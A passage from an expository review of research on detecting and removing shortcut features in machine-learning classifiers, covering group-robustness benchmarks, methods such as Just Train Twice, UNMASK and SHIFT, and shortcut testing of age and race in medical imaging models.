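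Schrouff and colleagues' work on recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs shows how much harder diagnosis becomes with a natural feature, here perceived gender. The table gives their results on data in which hair colour and gender were independent.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in outputs between genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.791 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 0.839 | 0.674 | 0.125 |
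| Balanced data, pretrained network | 0.874 | 0.726 | 0.111 |
| Original data with a penalty for unequal outputs | 0.813 | 0.146 | 0.001 |

Balancing again more than doubled worst-group accuracy, but unlike in the simple digit task, the worst group remained far below the average. Schrouff and colleagues suspected another hidden factor mainly because worst-group accuracy was low under the penalty.

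The evidence for this diagnosis is limited. The test set had only 400 images, and worst-group accuracy under the penalty varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.172). Schrouff and colleagues looked for the hidden factor among the other attributes recorded for the photographs, but none correlated strongly enough with hair colour in the balanced data to explain the result, though several weak correlations together might. They could check their explanation for the digits because they had drawn the cross themselves, but they had no record of the hidden factor in the photographs.

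## Benchmark studies of finding and removing shortcuts without feature annotations

Benchmark studies fall between experiments that plant a shortcut and audits of real products. The dataset includes annotations of the shortcut feature, but the repair method does not receive them. Researchers use them at the end to calculate worst-group accuracy. Four datasets recur in these studies.

| Dataset | Task | Annotated shortcut feature |
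|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs | Water or land in the background |
| CelebA | Recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities | The person's sex |
| MNLI | Decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words in the second sentence, which go with "contradiction" |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic online comments | Mention of one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female |

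### Inferring the missing groups

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a network's mistakes in place of annotations. They train a first network for a limited number of passes through the data and collect the set $E$ of training cases that it gets wrong. They then train a second network in which each of those cases counts $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(x, y),$$

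where $\ell$ is the training penalty for one case. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Averaged over the four datasets, the method closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and a method that uses annotations for every training case.

The method assumes that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, so its early errors are mostly cases where the shortcut misleads. This was only roughly true on Waterbirds. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group where ordinary training did worst, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Many of the other errors were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Removing these waterbirds on water from the set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from correcting class imbalance.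 Replacing each error with a random case from the same group made almost no difference, which suggests that the method works as a crude form of group reweighting.

The assumption fails if the first network trains for too long, because it eventually makes no errors on the training data. On Waterbirds, the method worked well with 40 to 60 passes through the data and worse with fewer or more. The assumption also fails when most errors have other causes. On MNLI, the worst group made up 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data, and worst-group accuracy rose by less than 5 points. Mislabelled cases also count as errors, so the second network gives extra weight to some wrong labels.

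Another approach is to look for groups in the network's representation. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues calculate the average representation of each class and treat cases that lie closer to another class's average than to their own as the minority group. For example, if a network relies heavily on a marker, a healthy film with that marker will lie closer to the pneumonia average.

In their model, the label $y$ and the shortcut $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and they agree with probability $\rho$. A case has the representation $(Ba, y)$ plus noise, where $B$ is the strength of the shortcut relative to the core feature. The average for class $y$ is then $((2\rho - 1)By,\, y)$. A case whose shortcut contradicts its label lies closer to the wrong average exactly when

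$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1.$$

If the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, it must be only slightly stronger than the core feature ($B > 1.05$). At 75% agreement it must be 1.4 times as strong, and at 55% more than three times. Below the threshold for a given agreement rate, no case lies on the wrong side, so the method finds nothing to repair even though the classifier may still use the shortcut. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases are a limitation. The opposite risk also exists in practice, because an unusual film can lie near the wrong average for reasons unrelated to a marker.

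When the groups separate, the repair takes little computation. Li and colleagues average the two groups within each class with equal weight, learn a simple transformation that moves every case in the class towards that average, and refit the final layer on equal numbers from both groups. Worst-group accuracy reached 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. When they learned the transformation from random groups instead, the Waterbirds figure was 74.0%, which is good evidence that the inferred groups matter.

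Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, don't assign cases to groups at all. They look for what the network treats as common to cases from different classes. For the class "waterbird", they collect held-out images that the network correctly calls waterbirds and others that it wrongly calls waterbirds. They then search for a few directions in the representation that are enough, by themselves, to make the final layer answer "waterbird" for both. If $v$ is the representation of an image and $P_A v$ is the part of it that lies along those directions, they refit the final layer by minimising

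$$\lambda\, \frac{L(v)}{L(P_A v)},$$

where $L$ is the average penalty for wrong answers. The new layer has to classify the full representation correctly and do badly when it receives only the shared part.

The method assumes that whatever leads a network to merge two classes is irrelevant to the task. If a healthy patient has an old scar that looks like pneumonia, the film shares clouding of the lung with real pneumonia films, so the method would train the classifier to rely less on clouding, which is the core feature. The method also needs informative mistakes. It brought little improvement on Waterbirds when Zheng and colleagues reused the training data, because the network already classified all of those images correctly.

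With held-out data, the method raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA and from 58.5% to 79.9% on CivilComments. However, on a set of chest X-rays, the method still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, so some of the gain doesn't come from finding the shortcut.

The boldest assumption is that the shortcut is the easiest feature to learn. *Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) applies it literally to census records, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. The method fits a linear model and deletes every feature whose weight is more than twice the average. It deleted capital gains, which had a weight of 23.6 against a threshold of 8.7. But capital gains are a form of income, so someone with large gains probably does have a high income.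 The repaired model no longer reacted when Rodriguez-Alvarez added large capital gains to low-income records, but a model can't react to a feature it no longer has, so this doesn't show that the model improved.

Li and colleagues give a neater counterexample. In a set of coloured handwritten digits, colour is the simplest feature whether the task is to read the digit or to name the colour. A rule that identifies shortcuts by simplicity alone must therefore be wrong about one of the two tasks.

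### The objection about choosing settings

All of these methods have settings that developers must choose, such as the number of training passes or the extra weight for errors. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and also reported results for choosing by average accuracy instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy for their method and for Learning from Failure, an earlier method that trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased, and gives more weight to cases the biased network gets wrong.

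| Method | Waterbirds, group labels used | Waterbirds, not used | CelebA, group labels used | CelebA, not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Without group labels for tuning, both methods did worse than the 72.6% and 47.2% that Liu and colleagues report for ordinary training. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that methods that claim to do without group information still depend on it for their best results. They also cite results of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA for ordinary training with settings chosen using group labels, so on Waterbirds a good choice of settings worked as well as training twice.

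Tuning can require few annotations. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with about 120 annotated validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with about 60. A developer who suspects a marker could annotate 120 films in an afternoon. The objection matters most when the developer suspects no particular feature and so doesn't know what to annotate.

Published comparisons can misreport which methods use group labels for validation. The main results table in *Let Samples Speak* lists Just Train Twice as not using them, but all its figures for that method are ones that Liu and colleagues obtained with such labels. The table also lists the method of Tsirigotis and colleagues as using them, although that method was designed to avoid them.

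Their reply to their own objection is to build one substitute for the missing annotations and use it for both training and validation. They first train a network on the images without any labels (self-supervised learning), then fit a simple linear classifier on top of it to predict the task label. They expect this classifier to follow the shortcut, so its answer $\hat y_{\text{proxy}}$ stands in for the shortcut feature. The main network, with output $h(x)_y$ for label $y$, then learns through

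$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p\,(y \mid \hat y_{\text{proxy}}(x))\right).$$

The added term already contains the proxy's information about the label. If 90% of the films that the proxy classifies as pneumonia do show pneumonia, the main network gains little by learning the marker too, and has to learn what the proxy misses. After training, the developer drops the term and uses $h$ alone.

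For validation, Tsirigotis and colleagues group cases by true label and proxy answer, then choose the settings with the best average accuracy across these groups or the best accuracy in the worst group. With no group labels at any stage, worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. The best comparable method that used group labels for validation reached 90.5% and 88.1%. This is a good answer to the objection on these two datasets, although the CelebA figure varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 3.7 points).

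The result depends on the proxy making the same mistakes as a classifier that relies on the shortcut. A proxy flexible enough to fit the whole training set no longer represents the shortcut, and the validation score becomes ordinary accuracy. On a set of corrupted photographs, the score's correlation with accuracy on balanced test data was 0.82 for the self-supervised proxy and 0.69 for one trained with labels throughout. A single proxy also can't represent two shortcuts separately, and when there are two, repairing one can strengthen the other.

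Shortcuts are even harder to remove when some groups are missing from the training data. Tsirigotis and colleagues used photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object, and the task was to name the object's shape. Each shape appeared in only some of six colours in training, but in all six in the test. With three colours per shape, ordinary training reached 47.7% accuracy, a method with full annotations reached 46.0%, and theirs reached 80.5%. They attribute the improvement to self-supervised pretraining. A version of their method with true colour annotations did much better again, so the proxy used in place of those annotations had not recovered the colour.

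Group information can also enter through the data itself. In the Waterbirds validation set, backgrounds are balanced within each class. Zheng and colleagues' *ShortcutProbe* retrains on half of that set, so it gets images in which the background no longer predicts the bird, even without group labels. In their comparison, last-layer retraining on the same half, balanced only by class, reached 90.3%, almost as much as ShortcutProbe's 90.8%. On CelebA, where the validation photographs have much the same correlation as the training ones, last-layer retraining reached only 72.2%, compared with 83.4% for ShortcutProbe. The CelebA result is therefore the better evidence for ShortcutProbe, since a developer's own held-out data will usually contain the same correlations as the training data.

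### UNMASK: shortcuts written as rules

The methods described so far infer unnamed groups or directions, so an auditor can't easily judge whether a method has found a marker or a symptom. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) write each suspected shortcut in a text dataset as a short rule that a program can evaluate as true or false. They tested the procedure mainly on two pretrained language models, BERT and the more thoroughly trained RoBERTa, after training both on MNLI.

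The search begins with a large language model, GPT-4o, reading 5,000 training texts in batches without their labels. It proposes superficial patterns, such as "the two sentences share more than two words", and writes a line of code to detect each one. A second language model checks whether the code matches the description and sends faulty rules back for rewriting. Removing duplicates reduced the 625 proposals for MNLI to 172.

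The next stage tests each rule against each label. Ravuru and Srivastava divide the texts into a discovery part and a smaller validation part. In the discovery part they apply Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the rule and label were unrelated. They correct for the large number of tests. A rule must also raise the odds of the label by a factor of at least 1.5, and the result must hold in the validation part. They then discard rules that are too common or too imprecise, merge those that tend to be true of the same texts, and keep the ten with the highest scores.

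Two further stages test whether the classifier relies on the remaining rules. The first is a quick screen that checks whether the classifier chooses the label associated with a rule unusually often on texts where the rule is true but a different label is correct. In the second, GPT-4o edits texts so that the rule becomes false while the correct label stays the same. The program checks the rule, and the other language model judges the label without being told what it should be. The rule counts as confirmed if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

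The table shows five of the ten rules for MNLI. The odds ratio is the odds of the associated label when the rule is true, divided by the odds when it is false. The change is the percentage-point change in BERT's probability for that label.

| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after edit | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
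| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models |
| The second sentence contains a negation word | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither model |

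The edits confirmed 9 of the 10 rules on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa. The rule with the highest odds ratio was not confirmed on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that strong correlations in the data need not affect the model. This rule is weak evidence for that, because its test had only 27 edited pairs and about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The change on BERT was as large as for some confirmed rules. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are stronger evidence, since both models received the same edits.

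One human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the right label and 98 removed the pattern. But an edit can make a rule false while expressing the same pattern in other words. In the example that Ravuru and Srivastava present as a success, the edit replaces "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The sentence still contains a negation, but "cannot" isn't on the rule's word list. An edit like this will tend to understate reliance on negation in general. The edit also made four rules false at once, so the measured change can't be attributed to any one of them.

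To repair the classifier, a program uses each confirmed rule and the task labels to divide the training data into groups, then draws equal numbers from each group. The rules replace the feature annotations, but the Fisher tests, the screen and the balanced groups all use task labels, so the full procedure can't run on unlabelled cases from a new hospital or website.

### What the rules repaired

Ravuru and Srivastava tried several repair methods with the same rules. For MNLI, they tested the repaired models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but where the second sentence often doesn't follow from the first. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". Guessing gives 50% accuracy on HANS. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose by 4.1 percentage points from 74.5%.

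The method behind these gains trains the whole network, not just the last layer. It does so alongside a small model whose only input is which rules are true, so the network learns mainly what the rules can't predict. It also gives extra weight to rare combinations of rule and label. Without the extra weight, BERT still reached 63.8%. Results varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 4 points.

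On CivilComments, last-layer retraining worked best, raising BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%. Ravuru and Srivastava quote 70.1% from earlier work that used hand-labelled groups. They did not rerun that experiment, and the difference is smaller than the variation between their own runs, so the result shows that rules can roughly replace hand labels here, not that they are better. Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues report 76.6% for last-layer retraining on CivilComments with class labels alone.

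The search for rules did contribute. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead used the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining was 64.8%, or 68.2% when they filtered candidate words through the same tests. The ten words were all insults, whereas the rules covered six of the eight annotated identities, missing only male and female. Testing reliance before the repair added less. Leaving out the one rule that failed a stricter version of the test raised worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points, again within the variation between runs.

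The objection about settings also applies to the choice of method. The best method for CivilComments was useless against the shortcuts in MNLI, and the best method for HANS raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to only 64.7%. Ravuru and Srivastava could tell which method suited each task because HANS and CivilComments include the necessary annotations. A developer with rules but no such test set would have to guess which method to use.

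Another of their comparisons shows how much worst-group accuracy can leave out. When they used the small-model method without extra weights on CivilComments, the rules produced lower worst-group accuracy than the ten insults did, 66.0% compared with 69.3%. Relative to the average of three simpler ways of finding features, the classifier built with the rules was more accurate on non-toxic comments for all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic comments for all eight, by up to 5.9 points. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts that mention, say, Black or LGBTQ people, but it missed more abuse aimed at them. Averaged over the 16 groups, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. Worst-group accuracy isn't enough to choose between them, because the better choice depends on what the website does with flagged posts.

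### A control with no confirmed shortcuts

Because the test had confirmed most of its candidates, Ravuru and Srivastava checked whether it could also reject candidates by running the procedure on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, where the task is to tell praise from criticism. The filter again produced ten rules for each set, such as "contains 'superb', 'excellent' or 'wonderful'", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty rules occurred often enough to test with edits, and none of those was confirmed. The average change in probability was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. Last-layer retraining with the unconfirmed rules left accuracy on IMDB almost unchanged, at 91.9% compared with 92.1%.

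This is evidence that editing a text doesn't by itself disturb the classifier, although it comes from one model and one training run. It doesn't show that the classifier ignores words of praise, because the edits had to keep each review's verdict. A review that lost the word "superb" still had to express approval in another way, which the classifier could recognise.

Ravuru and Srivastava explain the result by saying such words are what the task measures. By the same reasoning, insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Yet on CivilComments the rule "contains 'idiot', 'stupid' or similar" counts as a confirmed shortcut and has the largest effect of all, a fall of 66.8 points in BERT's probability of toxicity. The procedure defines as spurious any feature that shifts the probability of a label, much as Gardner and colleagues argue for single words. The edits therefore test whether the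 model relies on a feature, but they cannot determine whether it should rely on it.

The same difficulty appears in RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected chatbot answers, to which they applied only the search and the filter. In the safety section, the strongest rule was that the prompt asks for personal information and the answer refuses, with an odds ratio of 161. The refusal may be what makes that answer better, so someone who understands the task still has to read the list of rules, though reading ten lines of code takes far less work than annotating thousands of cases.

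The search will also miss features that are difficult to express as a rule in one line of code, such as a tone of voice, a writing style or a topic with no fixed vocabulary.

### Last-layer retraining in practice

Last-layer retraining is fast and leaves most of the network unchanged, but its benchmark results are uneven. On MNLI, it lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, with groups defined by label and negation. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the shortcuts in MNLI are spread over three labels in a way that a final layer can't separate, whereas those in CivilComments mostly favour the "toxic" label. This fits Schrouff and colleagues' point that a new final layer can't undo mixing in the representation.

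The fitting procedure also affects the results. With the penalty on large weights that the method's inventors recommend, three runs on BERT gave overall MNLI accuracies of 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7%, so a developer who ran the repair only once could have got any of these. On RoBERTa, all three runs gave between 87.3% and 87.6%.

The number of annotated images also limits how well a repair works. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used skin photographs in which coloured bandages appear with half of the benign lesions and almost none of the malignant ones. For ResNet-50, accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a bandage, depended strongly on how many annotated images per group were available for the repair.

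| Repair | 25 per group | 50 per group | 100 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 20.6% | 30.3% | 58.4% | 73.0% |
| Muting shortcut features | 74.9% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

Last-layer retraining with 25 or 50 images per group did worse than leaving the network unchanged. This is probably because the final layer of ResNet-50 takes about 2,000 inputs per image, and 100 or 200 images in total are too few to determine which inputs matter.

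The alternative in the bottom row uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, with each number intended to stand for one recognisable thing. Ahsan and colleagues find the 1% of these numbers that correlate most strongly with the presence of a bandage, set them to zero, and pass the result to the original final layer. The method worked almost as well when all the annotated images were benign, so a hospital would not need to find the rare malignant cases with bandages. But it still needs a record of which images show a bandage, and it depends on the network storing the bandage separately from the disease. With an older network, AlexNet, the method reached 58.9% with 200 images per group, compared with 66.1% for last-layer retraining.

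### SHIFT and the problem of an easy benchmark

A person can also identify a sparse autoencoder's shortcut features without annotated cases, by reading examples of what activates them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) proposed this method and named it SHIFT. Users of SHIFT find the features that most affect a classifier's output, have a person judge which are irrelevant to the task, and switch those off. They can then train the classifier a little further on the original data.

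SHIFT was tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, where the task was to tell nurses from professors. In the training data every nurse was a woman and every professor a man, so the data could not be balanced by gender. A simple classifier trained on a small language model's representation was right 63% of the time on balanced test data. After SHIFT and further training, its accuracy rose to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

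Other researchers then objected that the test was too easy. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues switched off, 10 came from the very start of the language model, where the representation encodes little more than each word's identity. Switching off only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76% for all 55 before further training. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% in the worst group. Most of the improvement for the worst group therefore came from suppressing particular words.

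The critics then tried a method without the autoencoder. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" from the biased training data and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group when it used an early layer of the language model. Accuracy was only 86.5% with the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, so deleting words did not match SHIFT in every comparison. With a different language model, even a classifier that averaged the initial word representations, and so ignored word order, reached 92.7%.

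The critics object to the dataset, not to SHIFT, which they think may well be useful. Deleting words works when a shortcut is a short list of words that anyone could write down. It would not help with a reward model (a program that scores chatbot answers) that scored answers that agree with the user above correct ones. No list of words separates agreement from correctness, and the critics knew of no study that had tried to separate them with SHIFT.

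## Retraining medical image models with the suspected feature strengthened or removed

Developers cannot delete a patient's age from a chest X-ray, and for many diseases a model should not ignore age, because older patients are at higher risk. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts a model's use of age as a shortcut only if it makes performance differ between age groups without considerably improving overall accuracy. The paper's method, ShorT (for "shortcut testing"), retrains a model many times with age information strengthened or weakened, and checks whether the performance gap between age groups changes too.

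### How shortcut testing works

The classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns a film into an internal representation, and a small "head" that predicts the disease from that representation. Brown and colleagues add another head that predicts the patient's age from the same representation. Training computes a gradient for each head, which shows how to adjust the shared extractor so that the head's predictions improve. The extractor's parameters $\theta$ change according to the combination

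$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{disease}} + \gamma\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{age}},$$

where each $L$ is the penalty for wrong predictions and $\gamma$ is a number that the researchers choose. If $\gamma$ is positive, the extractor learns to store more about age. If it is zero, the result is an ordinary disease classifier. If it is negative, training pushes the extractor to make age harder to predict, a technique called gradient reversal. Brown and colleagues used 25 values between −0.1 and 0.1 and trained five networks at each value from different random starting points, 125 in all.

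They then measure how strongly each network encodes age by freezing the extractor, fitting a new linear predictor of age to its representation, and recording the average error in years. A smaller error means stronger encoding. A network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years on average, while guessing the mean age for everyone was off by 13.6. An ordinary classifier for pleural effusion was off by 11.9, so it had picked up some information about age without being trained to.

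The measure of unfairness is called *separation*. For patients who have the disease ($y = 1$) and those who don't ($y = 0$), Brown and colleagues fit a logistic regression of the classifier's decision $\hat y$ on age $a$, then average the sizes of the two slopes:

$$\log \frac{P(\hat y = 1 \mid a, y)}{P(\hat y = 0 \mid a, y)} = \alpha_y + \beta_y a, \qquad S = \frac{|\beta_1| + |\beta_0|}{2}.$$

A value of zero means that neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate rises or falls steadily with age. Brown and colleagues describe a separation of 0.01 as a 10.5% change in performance per decade of life, since $e^{0.01 \times 10} \approx 1.105$. Strictly, the odds of a positive decision change by this factor. At a separation of 0.0384, the odds change by 47% per decade. If both slopes are positive, the detection rate could rise from 80% at age 50 to 85% at age 60, and the false-alarm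 rate from 20% to 27%.

Lastly, they calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the retrained networks' age error and separation. They leave out networks with an AUC below 0.8 to exclude any that are fair only because they diagnose badly. A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because it means networks with larger age errors, which encode age less, are fairer.

### Age and effusion

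Brown and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where patients with effusion were on average only three years older than those without it. They also made a biased version of the data by discarding films mainly from older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and a balanced version by discarding films until the ages in the two classes roughly matched. The table combines the correlations with figures from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022). The AUC and separation figures are for ordinary classifiers with no age head.

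| Data | Mean age with effusion | Mean age without | AUC | Separation | Correlation of age error with separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 | 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 55.8 | 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

As expected, the test found a weak shortcut in the original data, a strong one where age and effusion were tied more closely, and none after balancing. The biased classifier's higher AUC is no advantage, because it comes from test films with the same exaggerated age gap. Its performance fell when Brown and colleagues tested it on the other two versions of the data.

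Balancing the training data removed most of the unfairness without reducing accuracy. The age gap was small to begin with, so balancing required discarding only 7% of the films. Gradient reversal on the biased data roughly halved the separation and slightly reduced accuracy. The resulting networks were far less fair than those trained on balanced data.

The results for two other labels are less clear. The ordinary classifier for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) had a separation of 0.016 on the original data, worse than the effusion classifier, but the test detected no shortcut. Balancing the ages still reduced the separation to 0.006. Either the test missed a shortcut, or balancing also corrects other causes of unequal errors. For the label "abnormal", the correlation on the original data was significant but positive, so networks that encoded age more strongly were fairer, and reducing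 the encoding would have made the classifier less fair. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifier may have made too little use of age.

The supplement also reports a check on handwritten digits with a planted coloured square. The test raised a false alarm in 3 of 50 trials when colour and label were nearly unrelated, and detected the shortcut in all 50 when they were strongly related. At intermediate strengths it often found no shortcut. Edits that switched the square's colour suggested this was correct, because the digits were easy enough to recognise without the colour.

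### Why encoding is poor evidence

In the same experiment, Brown and colleagues selected networks whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so that all of them encoded age about equally well. Separation, the measure of unfairness, averaged 0.0016 (1.6% per decade) in the 24 networks trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) in the 43 trained on biased data. An auditor who measured only how well age could be read from the representation would have rated both groups about the same.

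Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, appear to contradict this. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the task, settings and repair method, and found that models that encoded demographics more strongly had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising films without any finding, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

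The two results are compatible. Yang and colleagues compare models trained on the same data for the same task, and within Brown and colleagues' biased data, stronger encoding also went with greater unfairness. The level of encoding becomes uninformative about fairness when the relation between age and disease differs between datasets, and an auditor with a single finished model doesn't know whether it does. Yang and colleagues' correlations are weaker evidence of cause, because their models differed in many settings that could affect encoding and fairness separately.

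A more direct test is to remove the encoded information from an existing representation. Askari and Golnari (2026, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*) trained 200 small classifiers on the frozen representations of three pretrained image models. When they erased the demographic information that a linear classifier could detect, age-related gaps in missed diagnoses shrank, so at least part of those gaps depended on that information.

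### Race, acne and stain

Brown and colleagues also applied their test to race, using chest X-rays from Stanford labelled for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The label was present for 19.8% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients. Here they measured encoding by the AUC for predicting race. A higher AUC means stronger encoding, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut, and they found a correlation of 0.469 (p < 0.001). Some of the retrained networks were fairer than the ordinary classifier and just as accurate, so the developer could have used one of those.

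They treat race as a social construct with no biological bearing on the diagnosis, which makes any reliance on it suspect. But strengthening the information about race may also have strengthened information about age. According to the supplement, Black patients in the training data were at least seven years younger on average than White patients of the same sex and diagnosis.

For acne, changing the amount of age information in the classifier had no statistically significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075), although acne had looked like a more obvious candidate for a shortcut. In a collection of skin photographs, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions. The classifier encoded age strongly, with an error of 9.6 years, and detected acne much less reliably in older patients. Its separation was between 0.058 and 0.076, higher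 than for effusion even on the biased data.

Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than the model's encoding of age probably causes most of the inequality. Acne may look different in older patients, the data may contain too few of them, or their photographs or diagnoses may be of lower quality. A developer would then need more examples of older patients with acne, and weakening the encoding of age would help little.

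That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The correlation for acne has the sign expected of a shortcut and is almost as large as the −0.224 that counted as evidence of one for effusion. Each figure comes from at most 125 networks, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The p-value also depends on how many networks the researchers train, so a larger experiment might have made the acne result statistically significant without making it more important. Brown and colleagues say that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its strength.

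*Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to kidney biopsies. Laboratories colour the tissue with one of four stains, which a network could identify almost perfectly. The task was to recognise a type of damage caused by lupus. Strengthening or weakening the stain information did not significantly change accuracy on this task, and Daouk and colleagues conclude that there was no measurable shortcut. They credit the variety of their data, which came from three hospitals.

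However, they compared overall accuracy, not error rates for each stain, so the biopsy experiment could have missed a shortcut like the one in the effusion experiment. There, strengthening the age information had no noticeable effect on accuracy either, although the test detected a shortcut through separation.

Gradient reversal proved risky when its weight was strongly negative. The network identified the stain less often than chance, which suggests that it still detected the stain but had learned to predict it wrongly. Its uncertainty about the disease rose from about 0.06 to 0.5. Rewarding the network for uncertain stain predictions kept those predictions at chance without this side effect, and needed no stain labels.

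### When the feature is a real risk factor

Brown and colleagues chose separation as their measure because age can affect the risk of disease. Separation compares patients with the same diagnosis, so a classifier can flag more older patients than younger ones and still score zero if more of the older patients are ill. A measure that required equal numbers of positive decisions at every age would penalise the classifier for reflecting a real difference in disease.

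They still recommend considering balancing, though they concede that this may seem counterintuitive. A real relation between age and disease in the training hospital may differ where the classifier is used. A model can also give age too much weight at the expense of direct evidence in the image, in effect stereotyping the patient. It is then more likely to miss effusion in a young person, because most people with effusion are older. Retraining lets a developer measure how much balancing reduces accuracy, and for effusion there was no reduction. However, AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks patients, so it wouldn't reveal the over-corrected probabilities that balancing can produce when a feature truly matters.

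Going further and removing all trace of a demographic feature can be harmful. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, distinguish two targets. The representation can have the same distribution in every group overall, or the same distribution among patients with the same diagnosis. If it is the same overall, the classifier must flag equal shares of both groups. When the disease is present in shares $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ of the groups, the error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ then satisfy

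$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

With the cardiomegaly rates of 19.8% and 11.5%, the two error rates would have to total at least 8.3 percentage points, however clear the films were.

Their experiments support the warning more strongly for tables of personal data than for X-rays. On one Dutch dataset, aligning the groups overall increased the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. On X-rays labelled for cardiomegaly, from which they had removed half of the women with the disease, the same method reduced the gap from 0.09 to 0.05 and lowered AUC by only 0.01. Aligning the groups within each diagnosis reduced the gap further, to 0.01.

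Both treatments widened the gap between men and women in the share of flagged patients who were actually ill, from 0.09 to 0.17 with overall alignment and to 0.15 with alignment by diagnosis. Neither treatment fully removed sex from the representation, so complete removal might have had larger effects.

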